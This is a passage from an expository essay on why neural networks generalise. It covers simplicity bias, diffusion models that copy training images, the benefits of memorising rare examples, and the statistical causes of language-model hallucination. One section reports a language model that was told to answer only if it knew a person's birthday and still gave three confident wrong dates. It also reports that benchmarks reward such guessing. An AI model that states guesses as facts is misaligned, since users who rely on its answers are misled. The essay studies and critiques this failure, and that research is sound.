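Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that even if training favours simple functions, this doesn't explain why those functions should be accurate. The counting argument relied only on there being few functions, not on their being short. Two million long and convoluted functions, listed before anyone saw the labels, would have given the same odds. The classical theorems likewise connect generalisation to the simplicity of a *class* of functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single function.

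Their other objection is that the simplicity of a single function depends on how we describe it. In the two-weight example, if we measure the second feature in units ten times larger, the training input $(1,2)$ becomes $(1,0.2)$. The least-norm solution, converted back to the old units, is then $(4.81,0.096)$ instead of $(1,2)$, and its output for the input $(2,1)$ is 9.7 instead of 4. Each solution is the simplest in its own units. Zhang and colleagues found a real case of this on MNIST. When they passed the digits through a standard image filter before fitting, the norm of the least-norm solution rose from about 220 to 390, yet its test error halved, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

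Defenders can cite theorems that seem to fill the gap. The compression bounds described earlier apply to one particular trained network and depend on the length of its file. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) uses a norm-based bound to prove that, for certain normally distributed data, the population loss of the least-norm solution approaches the best possible as the amount of data grows. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that a norm-based bound still works by defining a class of functions, those with a norm below some limit. They add that a compression bound is tight only if the data allow a short description in a language fixed beforehand. Both kinds of bound depend partly on an assumption about the data.

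That seems right, but it may be less damaging than it sounds. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that any explanation of why networks do well on photographs must include some fact about photographs. The remaining disagreement is about where that fact comes from, and Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three answers.

One possible reason that datasets are simple is that the world itself is simple. This seems too general to explain much, and it would be circular to infer a simple world from the success of machine learning and then use it to explain that success. Another possible reason is that people make datasets simple by the way they collect and sort them. This fits ImageNet well, since its creators kept a picture only if most of the workers labelling it agreed on its category. It fits less well for text gathered from the internet with little sorting.

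The third answer relies on assumptions that hold in particular domains rather than on a universal principle. Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have characteristic statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of common networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. This answer is the most promising of the three because researchers can test it one domain at a time. It also implies that a bias's success with photographs is little reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

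### One theory for several effects

Litman and Guo try to derive most of these effects together. They follow a network's outputs instead of its weights. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the sensitivity of each training output to each parameter, $J_Q$ the same for test outputs, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the training outputs. A small step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the two sets of outputs by

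$$-\eta\,JJ^\top g \quad\text{and}\quad -\eta\,J_QJ^\top g.$$

Both contain $J^\top g$. If an error pattern makes this product zero, it changes no parameter and so can't affect any test output. Litman and Guo use the term *reservoir* for the error patterns that a whole training run never reduces, and *signal channel* for the rest.

If the sensitivities stay constant during training, the network behaves like a linear model. By time $t$, training has then removed a fraction $1-e^{-ts^2/n}$ of an error pattern to which the parameters have sensitivity $s$. It removes patterns with high sensitivity first, as in spectral bias, and if it continues indefinitely, the weights converge to the solution nearest their starting point. Fitting one more pattern lowers the test error only if the square of the pattern's true signal exceeds the noise variance, which produces the rises and falls of double descent.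 If the sensitivities change, useful patterns can move from the reservoir into the signal channel late in training, which Litman and Guo identify with grokking.

Their explanation that benign interpolation happens because noise is trapped in the reservoir is harder to accept as it stands. With constant sensitivities, an error in the reservoir stays in the training loss, so a network that has fitted every noisy label has no noise left in the reservoir. A separate formula in their appendix covers networks that have fitted the noise. Fitted noise does little harm if the patterns that carry it move the training outputs much more than the test outputs, as the faint directions did in the earlier example.

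Litman and Guo rely on averaging to handle noise within the signal channel. A push shared by all batches grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random pushes grow only as its square root. After 10,000 steps of equal size, the shared push adds up to 10,000 steps' worth of movement and the random pushes to about 100. But when a dataset is used repeatedly, a wrong label pushes the same way in every epoch. The bound therefore needs a further assumption that limits how much one example can change the run, and it includes a term that grows with the number of steps and is divided by $\sqrt n$.

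Litman and Guo also prove that under squared loss, the changes in the test outputs are an exact linear function of the changes in the training outputs, even if the sensitivities change a great deal. But computing that function requires the sensitivities along the whole training run, so the theorem describes a finished run and doesn't predict whether a new one will generalise. The signal channel also doesn't separate rules from memories by itself. In an experiment with 20% wrong labels, it contained both the real structure and the wrong labels, because fitting either lowers the training loss. To rank them, Litman and Guo add a measure of complexity. Their theorem holds for a very wide range of such measures, so someone still has to choose one that suits the data. That choice relies on the same assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues found missing from the appeal to simplicity.

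## Why would an image generator that fits its objective perfectly produce only copies?

Many different classifiers can fit the same training examples perfectly, and a good inductive bias can favour one that also classifies new photographs well. But the training objective for *diffusion models*, the networks behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, has a single exact minimiser, and a generator that reached it would only reproduce its training images. Real generators copy some of their training data but mostly make new pictures, so they must fall short of that minimum.

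### Making images by removing noise

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to every pixel of a training image $x$ and training a network to recover the original. In the simplest version, the noisy image is $y=x+\sigma z$, where $z$ holds a standard normal random number for each pixel and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The loss is the squared distance between $x$ and the network's output, averaged over images, draws of noise and noise levels. The highest noise levels leave almost nothing of the image visible.

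To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. If the network's output at noise level $\sigma$ is $D$, a step down to level $\sigma'$ replaces $y$ with

$$D+\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,(y-D).$$

Halving the noise level therefore moves the picture halfway towards the network's current guess. Whatever remains at noise level zero is the new image. (Many generators also add a little fresh noise at each step.)

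The network can only estimate the clean image, because many clean images could have led to the same noisy one. Under squared error, the best estimate is the average of those images, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy input. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) shows that good estimates are enough for good generation, because the KL divergence from the population distribution to the generator's distribution is at most the network's excess population loss, added up over noise levels with suitable weights. The population loss is therefore an excellent objective here, and the problem again comes from replacing the population with a sample.

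### The exact minimiser

Suppose the dataset contains $n$ images, all different. Given that the original was $x_i$, the probability density of the noisy image $y$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Training uses all the images equally often, so by Bayes' rule the probability that $y$ came from $x_i$ is

$$w_i(y)=\frac{\exp(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)}.$$

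If the network outputs $D$ for this input, its expected loss is $\sum_i w_i(y)\,\|x_i-D\|^2$. The derivative with respect to $D$ is zero when

$$D^*(y)=\sum_i w_i(y)\,x_i.$$

The optimal denoiser for the dataset therefore outputs an average of the training images, weighted by their closeness to the noisy input.

In a simple example, each image is a single pixel, the two training examples are −1 and +1, and the noisy input is 0.2. The squared distances from the input to the examples are 1.44 and 0.64, so the weight on +1 is $e^{0.4/\sigma^2}$ times the weight on −1. At noise level 0.5, this ratio is 4.95, the weights are 0.832 and 0.168, and the output is 0.664. At noise level 0.1, the ratio is $e^{40}$, and the output differs from 1 by less than $10^{-17}$.

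Suppose the two examples were a sample from a standard normal distribution. The best denoiser for that whole distribution outputs $y/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is very different from the output of the best denoiser for the two examples alone when there is little noise.

| Noise level | Best output for the two examples | Best output for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.100 |
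| 0.5 | 0.664 | 0.160 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.198 |

Suppose generation starts from 0.2 at noise level 0.5, and the noise level then steps down to 0.25, 0.1 and 0. With the dataset's optimal denoiser, the value goes to 0.43, then 0.77, then 1, which is a training example. With the population's denoiser, the same steps end at 0.17, a new value. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, derive the minimiser for several ways of adding noise and prove that generating with it leads back to the training data. Collecting enough images to avoid copying at the minimum is impractical because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, as Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*.

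Unlike in classification, the noise can turn any training image into any noisy picture, however improbable. The objective therefore fixes the best output for every possible input, leaving nothing for an inductive bias to determine. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that the minimum loss isn't zero. A noisy input can come from more than one training image. At noise level 0.5, for example, an input of 0.2 could have come from −1.

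Fresh noise doesn't prevent a perfectly fitted network from copying. Although the network never trains on exactly the same input twice, the minimiser already averages over all possible noise. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) cites a study by Bertrand and colleagues, who found that randomness in the training targets doesn't drive generalisation and concluded that a model generalises precisely when its network fails to fit the optimum.

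### Two training times

Bonnaire and colleagues trained a denoiser with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, converted to 32×32-pixel greyscale. The denoiser was a *U-Net*, a mostly convolutional network that processes images at several resolutions. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 faces and counted a face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They measured quality with the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images.

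The models generated good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. They began producing copies later, after roughly 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 images, none of the generated faces were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were after 1.62 million. With 32,768 images, copying would start after nearly 10 million steps at the same rate, and the losses on training and test images were still close after 11 million.

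Between the two times, the generator makes good new faces, and this period gets longer as the dataset grows. These figures suggest that with fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before the faces became good. Stopping training early can therefore prevent copying if there are enough images. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality with much larger networks and other kinds of data. They trained U-Nets of about half a billion parameters on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on captioned pictures, and trained a transformer to fill in masked characters in text. For CIFAR-10, they fitted the trend on datasets of up to 2,048 images and used it to predict when copying would begin with 16,384. The prediction was within 12% of the measured time.

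### Why more images delay copying

The obvious explanation is that a network may start to copy an image after training on it enough times. With batches of 512 and 300 training steps for every image in the dataset, it trains on each image about 150,000 times, whether the dataset holds 1,000 images or 30,000.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether repetition causes copying by training networks on datasets of 128 to 512 images and using the whole dataset in every step. After a given number of steps, every network had therefore seen each of its images the same number of times. The step at which copying started still grew in proportion to the number of images, so a network with 512 images needed about four times as many repetitions of each as one with 128. If repetition were the cause, copying would have started at the same step for every dataset size.

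Favero and colleagues offer a better explanation. At low noise, the exact minimiser has a small region around each training image in which it pulls every input towards that image. Only one in $n$ training inputs falls in any given region, so each region supplies only $1/n$ of the average gradient and takes about $n$ times as long to fit. The structure that all the images share has the same total weight however many images there are. Favero and colleagues prove for kernel methods, a simpler class of models, that the time to fit these regions grows at least in proportion to $n$, while the time to learn the shared structure doesn't depend on $n$. Spectral bias also slows the fitting of these regions because they are sharp, local features.

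The evidence on repetition is somewhat mixed. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 128 images and found that copying began after a number of steps inversely proportional to batch size, and so after roughly the same number of repetitions per image. Favero and colleagues instead report that the number of steps was essentially the same for small batches and the full dataset. The full-batch control still shows that repetition can't be the whole cause, at least for small datasets, but batch size may matter more under some training settings than others.

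### Parameters, step sizes and architecture

A network with too few parameters can't represent the exact minimiser, however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues treat this as a separate case, in which the dataset exceeds a size that depends on the network and copying never happens. But having too few parameters can't explain why a network produces original images before it starts copying. One of Favero's half-billion-parameter networks produced no copies of its 16,384 training images when stopped early, although it had begun to copy them by the end of training.

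The effects of network and dataset size also don't depend simply on the ratio of parameters to data. In Marion and Wu's experiments, larger datasets delayed copying and larger networks hastened it, but both improved the best images made before copying began. Bonnaire and colleagues found that widening the network shortened the training time needed for good images and the time before copying began by about the same factor. The dataset size at which good images and copies appear together therefore hardly changed between 1 million and 16 million parameters.

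Large training steps might also keep a network away from the minimum. In the example with −1 and +1, the exact minimiser has a slope of $1/\sigma^2$ at zero, which is 4 at noise level 0.5 and 100 at noise level 0.1. A network that reproduces such a steep function is at a sharply curved minimum of the loss. Gradient descent can't settle there if the step size times the curvature is more than 2, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it had to cover. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taking a Big Step* that, for one-dimensional data and two-layer networks, training can't settle arbitrarily close to the exact minimiser when the noise level $\sigma$ is small and the step size is at least of order $\sigma^2$.

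This theorem describes where training can eventually settle, but training usually stops long before that. Marion and Wu found that larger steps improved the images during training, before copying began, and the theorem doesn't cover that period. Copying also set in at ordinary step sizes once training had run long enough, so large steps probably help prevent copying without being the main protection against it.

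Architecture has more to do with what a network learns before it copies. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that, near a noisy photograph, a trained U-Net works roughly like a filter that suppresses all patterns except waves that follow the picture's contours and smooth areas, which suits photographs well. They then trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns would have been better, and the networks still partly used the waves. This suggests a bias in the network and not just a property of photographs.

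Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, emphasise the small filters that convolutional networks apply across the whole image. A denoiser limited to small patches can't tell which training image is nearest to the whole image. It can move each patch towards a similar patch in the training data, but those patches may come from different images, so the result can be a new combination.

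However, neither bias can explain originality in general. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence of the wave patterns in convolutional networks, but transformers don't appear to have them. But Favero's text model was a transformer, and it too generalised first and copied later. The U-Nets copied despite their architecture when they were trained for long enough.

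Marion and Wu consider it essentially settled that large generators don't copy because the time to copying grows with the dataset and training stops first. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* still calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise, and if so, why. The disagreement is limited, since all these accounts accept that the exact minimiser copies and that a model must stay away from it to produce original images. The accounts are also compatible, because parameters and step size limit where training can end, the dataset's size affects how long it takes to get there, and architecture shapes what the network learns on the way. The evidence for timing is the strongest, because experimenters can watch the same network go from making new images to copying.

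### Overfitting without copying

A growing difference between training loss and test loss is often the first sign of copying, but it can appear well before copying begins. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) mathematically analyse the *lazy regime*, in which a network is so wide that how strongly its outputs respond to each parameter barely changes during training. They assume that the number of training images is comparable to the number of pixels in each image, $d$, and find three phases.

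The denoiser first learns which pixels tend to vary together, over a time proportional to $d$, and the population loss reaches its lowest value. Over a longer time, which grows as a higher power of $d$, the training loss falls almost to zero. The network achieves this with narrow bumps around the training images, while everywhere else it gradually loses what it had learned and treats the whole input as noise. It approaches the exact minimiser and starts to copy the training images only after a time that grows faster than any power of $d$.

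The population loss differs between the last two phases. A denoiser that treats its whole input as noise outputs the average image, so its squared error is the variance of the images. The exact minimiser outputs a training image. The squared distance between two independent images is on average twice the variance, so the exact minimiser's population loss is twice as high.

In the middle phase, the bumps don't affect generation, because a path that starts from random noise in a space with very many dimensions almost never comes close enough to a training image to reach a bump. The generator has overfitted its objective without copying anything, but its samples don't follow the population distribution either. This differs from the benign overfitting of linear regression, where fitting the noise barely changed the predictions for new inputs. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion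 Models* (2026) likewise treats the absence of benign overfitting in diffusion models as well established by both experiment and proof.

Practical generators can't be in this regime, though. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that a lazy model of this kind generates only normally distributed images, which reproduce at most the average and the correlations between pixels. Real faces have much more structure, so a generator that produces convincing faces must have changed its internal features during training or benefited from its architecture.

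### New images need not be correct

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of faces, then generated images from both using the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks copied faces from their own sets. With 100,000 each, they produced nearly identical new faces. Favero and colleagues repeated this with 2,048 faces each and compared the outputs during training. The two networks generated nearly the same faces until copying began, after which each network's outputs moved towards its own training set.

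Agreement of this kind is good evidence that a network has learned something beyond its sample. It doesn't prove that the result is right, because two networks with the same inductive bias could share the same errors. The standard measures of image quality don't show whether a network has learned more than its sample either. Marion and Wu found that FID was almost the same against training images as against test images throughout training, even as the generator went from producing new images to producing copies. Both sets come from the same distribution, so a generator close to one is necessarily close to the other.

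To check correctness directly, Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar. The grammar starts with one hidden symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with a pair, chosen at random from several allowed pairs. With 16 symbols, four allowed pairs per symbol and three rounds of replacement, it can produce 262,144 strings of eight symbols. Theory predicts that a model needs to train on about 4,096 of them to learn all the rules.

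A model trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only when it was copying. A model trained on 16,384 reached an error rate below 15% before it began copying. Its new strings used the different rules about equally often, as the grammar does, so it had learned the probabilities as well as the rules.

Favero and colleagues also trained a model on a deeper grammar with five levels. Learning all of it would have taken roughly 10,000 strings, but they supplied only 1,024. The model learned the rules for symbols close together but never those of the two deepest levels, which connect distant parts of a string. Before it began to copy, it produced new strings that were locally correct, but most broke the rules for the string as a whole.

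## Is memorising examples ever the right thing to do?

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner sometimes has to memorise individual labels to reach the lowest population loss available to it. This could explain why the most accurate classifiers tend to fit their whole training set. The cases so far don't explain it, because memorising in them was either a defect or, in benign overfitting, harmless, and a regularised learner that ignored the noise could do just as well.

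### Rare cases that look like mistakes

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a *long tail*. He assumes that one example from a subgroup helps a learner label the rest of that subgroup, and that examples from other subgroups often don't.

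Suppose a learner has 1,000 examples with yes-or-no labels. Half of all examples come from 500 "atypical" subgroups, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 "outlier" subgroups, each with a probability of one in a million. On average, about 184 atypical subgroups and 500 outlier subgroups will appear exactly once in the data. Memorising the label of an atypical example gives the right answer for a thousandth of all future examples. Memorising an outlier's label is almost useless, because its subgroup will hardly ever come up again. But the learner has seen each of these 684 subgroups only once, so it can't tell the atypical ones from the outliers.

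If the learner fits all 684 *singletons* and guesses on subgroups it has never seen, it will be wrong on about 34% of new examples. If it guesses on the singletons' subgroups too, it will be wrong on about 43%. Ignoring only the outliers would raise the error by only 0.025 percentage points, but the learner would need to know the subgroups' frequencies to do that. Its best available strategy is therefore to fit everything, including 500 labels that contribute almost nothing to its accuracy.

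In general, each singleton that a learner gets wrong adds to its population loss the expected frequency of a subgroup seen once,

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. In the example, $\tau_1$ is 0.00027. Feldman also works out a more realistic case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, in which the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then singletons. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

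Not memorising adds almost no error if no subgroups have frequencies near $1/n$, because each subgroup is then either common enough to appear many times in the dataset or too rare to affect the overall error much.

The same reasoning applies when some labels are wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong, a singleton's label is still right nine times out of ten, which beats guessing, so the learner should fit it. But if one label disagrees with nineteen others from the same subgroup, the learner should ignore it. Feldman notes that classical generalisation bounds would lead to the opposite policy for singletons. Such a bound has to hold even if every singleton is an outlier, so an engineer who used it to decide how much to memorise would fit none of them.

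Some tasks require a learner to store information about the examples themselves, not just their labels. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025) discusses an earlier proof that a learner with a single relevant example may need to store a number of bits proportional to the example's length, even though most of those bits are irrelevant to the task.

### Testing the argument on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real data. They define the memorisation of a label as the probability that a network gets the example right after training on it, minus the probability when that example is left out. Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training data, and compared the networks that had trained on a given example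 with those that hadn't. They made the same comparison on test images to estimate the *influence* of one training example on each image.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest but notable, because the memorised images contributed more to accuracy than random ones even though they included the outliers and mislabelled images.

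The theory also predicts that single memorised examples should help a network classify particular test images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, but only 35 in MNIST, whose digits vary much less. The ImageNet pairs included 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with only one training image.

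Retraining on CIFAR-100 without the influential training images lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images paired with those training images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

Some of this benefit is an artefact, since influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or pictures from the same photo shoot. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those were between similar images from different sources. Memorising rare examples therefore seems to help, though by a few percentage points at most on these datasets.

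There is some evidence for text too. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested Feldman's theory on language tasks and found that removing the most memorised examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how closely typical datasets resemble the theoretical settings that require memorising, and warns that memorising may do harm when many labels are wrong.

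Compressing a network or training it to protect privacy limits how much it can memorise. If the argument is right, both will tend to reduce accuracy most on the groups with the fewest examples.

### Storing facts and learning a rule together

With enough examples, a learner might find a rule for recognising a rare kind of bird, but it can't work out someone's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it sees. Language contains both kinds of information. A rule turns "jump" into "jumped", but a speaker has to remember that "go" becomes "went".

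Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, built a simple mathematical model of this mixture. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. Its label is

$$y=\begin{cases}\text{sign}(w_\star\cdot x) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon\\ \pm1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

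The fixed weights $w_\star$, called the teacher, define the rule, and the random labels are the facts. The learner is given neither the teacher nor any indication of which labels are facts, so facts are indistinguishable from label noise during training. The test is different because the learner must recall the random labels of old inputs as well as apply the rule to new ones.

A linear classifier can't do both well. If it found the teacher's exact weights, it would get only half the facts right. Farné and colleagues therefore studied kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to each training input. In their setting, with very large $d$, it is enough to consider similarities of the form

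$$K(\rho)=\mu_1^2\,\rho+\mu_\star^2\,\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for two unrelated ones. The first term lets the model learn the rule. The second is negligible between different inputs, so it can store the label of one training input with almost no effect on the others, much as the faint directions did in benign overfitting.

The storage term also affects the rule, because it smooths it just as weight decay would. Under squared loss, with a weight decay of $\lambda$, the best total amount of smoothing is

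$$\lambda+\mu_\star^2=\mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right).$$

This is $0.94\,\mu_1^2$ when 10% of the labels are facts and $5.3\,\mu_1^2$ when half are. If $\mu_\star^2$ alone equals this total, the best weight decay is zero. The model then recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can. If $\mu_\star^2$ is smaller, learning the rule well requires some weight decay, which makes the model forget facts. If $\mu_\star^2$ is larger, the model can recall every fact but learns the rule less accurately.

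When 10% of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per dimension, the best kernel gets the rule wrong on 20.8% of new inputs, close to the lowest possible error for any method, 20.1%. But the difference grows with more data. The kernel's error falls as the inverse square root of the number of examples, while the lowest possible error falls as the inverse of that number, so a tenfold improvement takes the kernel a hundred times as much data instead of ten times. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and still store the facts.

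They also tried a version with CIFAR-10 photographs, in which networks had to tell cats from dogs and memorise random labels for 1,228 automobiles. After training each network, they refitted only its last layer, using different amounts of weight decay. With random, untrained features, the network forgot a substantial share of the automobile labels at the weight decay that worked best for cats and dogs. With the features of a trained four-layer network, it still recalled every label at the best weight decay. The result is encouraging, but the task may be easier than the theoretical one because the facts all concern automobiles and the rule concerns only cats and dogs.

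### Estimating how much is still unseen

A network can store only the facts that occur in its data. The *Good–Turing estimate* shows how much is missing. If 200 of 1,000 observed mentions are of items seen exactly once, about 20% of future mentions will be of items not seen at all.

To see why, we can remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random and treat it as new. Its item is missing from the other 999 only if it occurred once, which has a probability of 200 in 1,000. For a sample of $n$ mentions, an item of probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected share of future mentions that are unseen, and $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to the expected share of singletons in the sample. The two are almost equal when $p$ is small. In the example with atypical and outlier subgroups, singletons make up 68.4% of the data, and 68.3% of new examples come from unseen subgroups.

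### Why a well-calibrated language model invents facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this estimate to explain one kind of *hallucination*, a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. It distinguishes arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can work out from rules.

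The argument depends on *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability occur about that often in real text. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays occur only once in it. Then about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training text. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to birthday statements it wasn't trained on, but it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

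A model at the exact minimum of the training loss would avoid these errors. It would only repeat birthdays from the training text, so if that text were accurate, everything the model produced would be true. But it would be badly calibrated, because it would give no probability to the fifth of statements that have not yet appeared. These errors therefore arise when a model matches the population distribution better than a lookup table does.

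Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know", which never counts as an error. They assume that the training text contains no false answers, that it comes from the same distribution of questions as the test, and that each question's correct answer was picked at random, independently of the others. The *singleton rate*, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, ignoring "I don't know", divided by the number of training examples $N$. With 99% probability, the share of the model's responses that are wrong is then at least

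$$\text{sr}-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, this minimum is about 19% with a billion examples, but only 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is about equal to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

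A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated unless the training text does the same. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes the calibration error $\delta$ towards zero, because if the model gave its likelier answers too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the population loss.

The result applies only to *base models*, which have learned from text and had no further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Yet when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame the way developers score finished models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give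 no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

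*Innovation* (2026) notes that the original framework defines truth only by the distribution of documents. If that distribution is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The assumption that unseen facts are arbitrary is also often too strong. For instance, someone's nationality is good evidence of their first language.

Experiments support the direction of the effect more than its exact size. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), simulations by Miao and Kearns confirmed that changing how much of the training data is novel changes the hallucination rate as predicted. But *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the weights on singletons and miscalibration vary widely between models and datasets. It also reports that deliberately miscalibrating a model,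 by concentrating its probability on well-learned facts, reduced hallucination.

The theory also does not explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala expect most published articles to be mentioned several times in the training text, so they see no statistical reason for a model to make up references. Such errors must have another cause, perhaps the model's limited capacity.

### When memorising is a failure

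Memorising a person's birthday is consistent with modelling the data-generating process, because the birth is part of what produced the text and no rule would predict the date. Memorising a single label from a rare subgroup is a reasonable substitute for a rule that the data can't yet support, and a good learner should need it less as more examples arrive. Memorising a wrong label captures nothing about the subject, but a learner that can't recognise such errors may have to memorise them too in order to keep the valid rare cases.

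Memorising is a failure when the data do support a rule and the network stores the answers instead. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes a harmful form of this. Suppose 95 of 100 photographs of cows show grass, and a network learns to recognise the grass. If it then memorises the other five photographs, its training loss can fall to zero, leaving no training signal to learn what a cow looks like. If it could not memorise the exceptions, it would have to find a better rule to lower the loss further.

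Feldman and Zhang's score can't distinguish these cases. It shows only that one kind of network failed to predict a label from the other examples, and a better learner might have predicted it.

A stored fact can also go out of date. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) contrasts "Paris is the capital of France", which is worth memorising, with "Biden is the president of the United States". The second was true when the paper appeared and is now false, but a model that memorised it would still have a low loss on text from 2024.

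## Does a low loss on held-out data show that the process has been learned?

Suppose a finished classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 held-out photographs right. If nobody used those photographs to build or choose it, and they are independent draws from the population distribution, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{10{,}000}}=0.003,$$

or 0.3 percentage points. Its accuracy on the population distribution is therefore very probably between 89.4% and 90.6%. The number of parameters doesn't enter the calculation, so the estimate is just as good for an enormous network as for a tiny one.

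Held-out data can also show that a network has overfitted. If the training accuracy is within 1.5 points of the population accuracy, a formula that Schmidt derives gives at most about a 2% chance that the training accuracy will differ by more than 3 points from the accuracy on 10,000 held-out examples. A training accuracy of 94% would therefore be strong evidence that this classifier has overfitted by more than 1.5 points.

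### Reusing a test set

A test set is also a finite sample, so a team that chooses models by their test scores is optimising a second proxy. The best score will tend to be too high, as with the programs that guessed coin tosses. If 1,000 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent mistakes on 10,000 photographs, though, the best score will typically be only about one percentage point too high.

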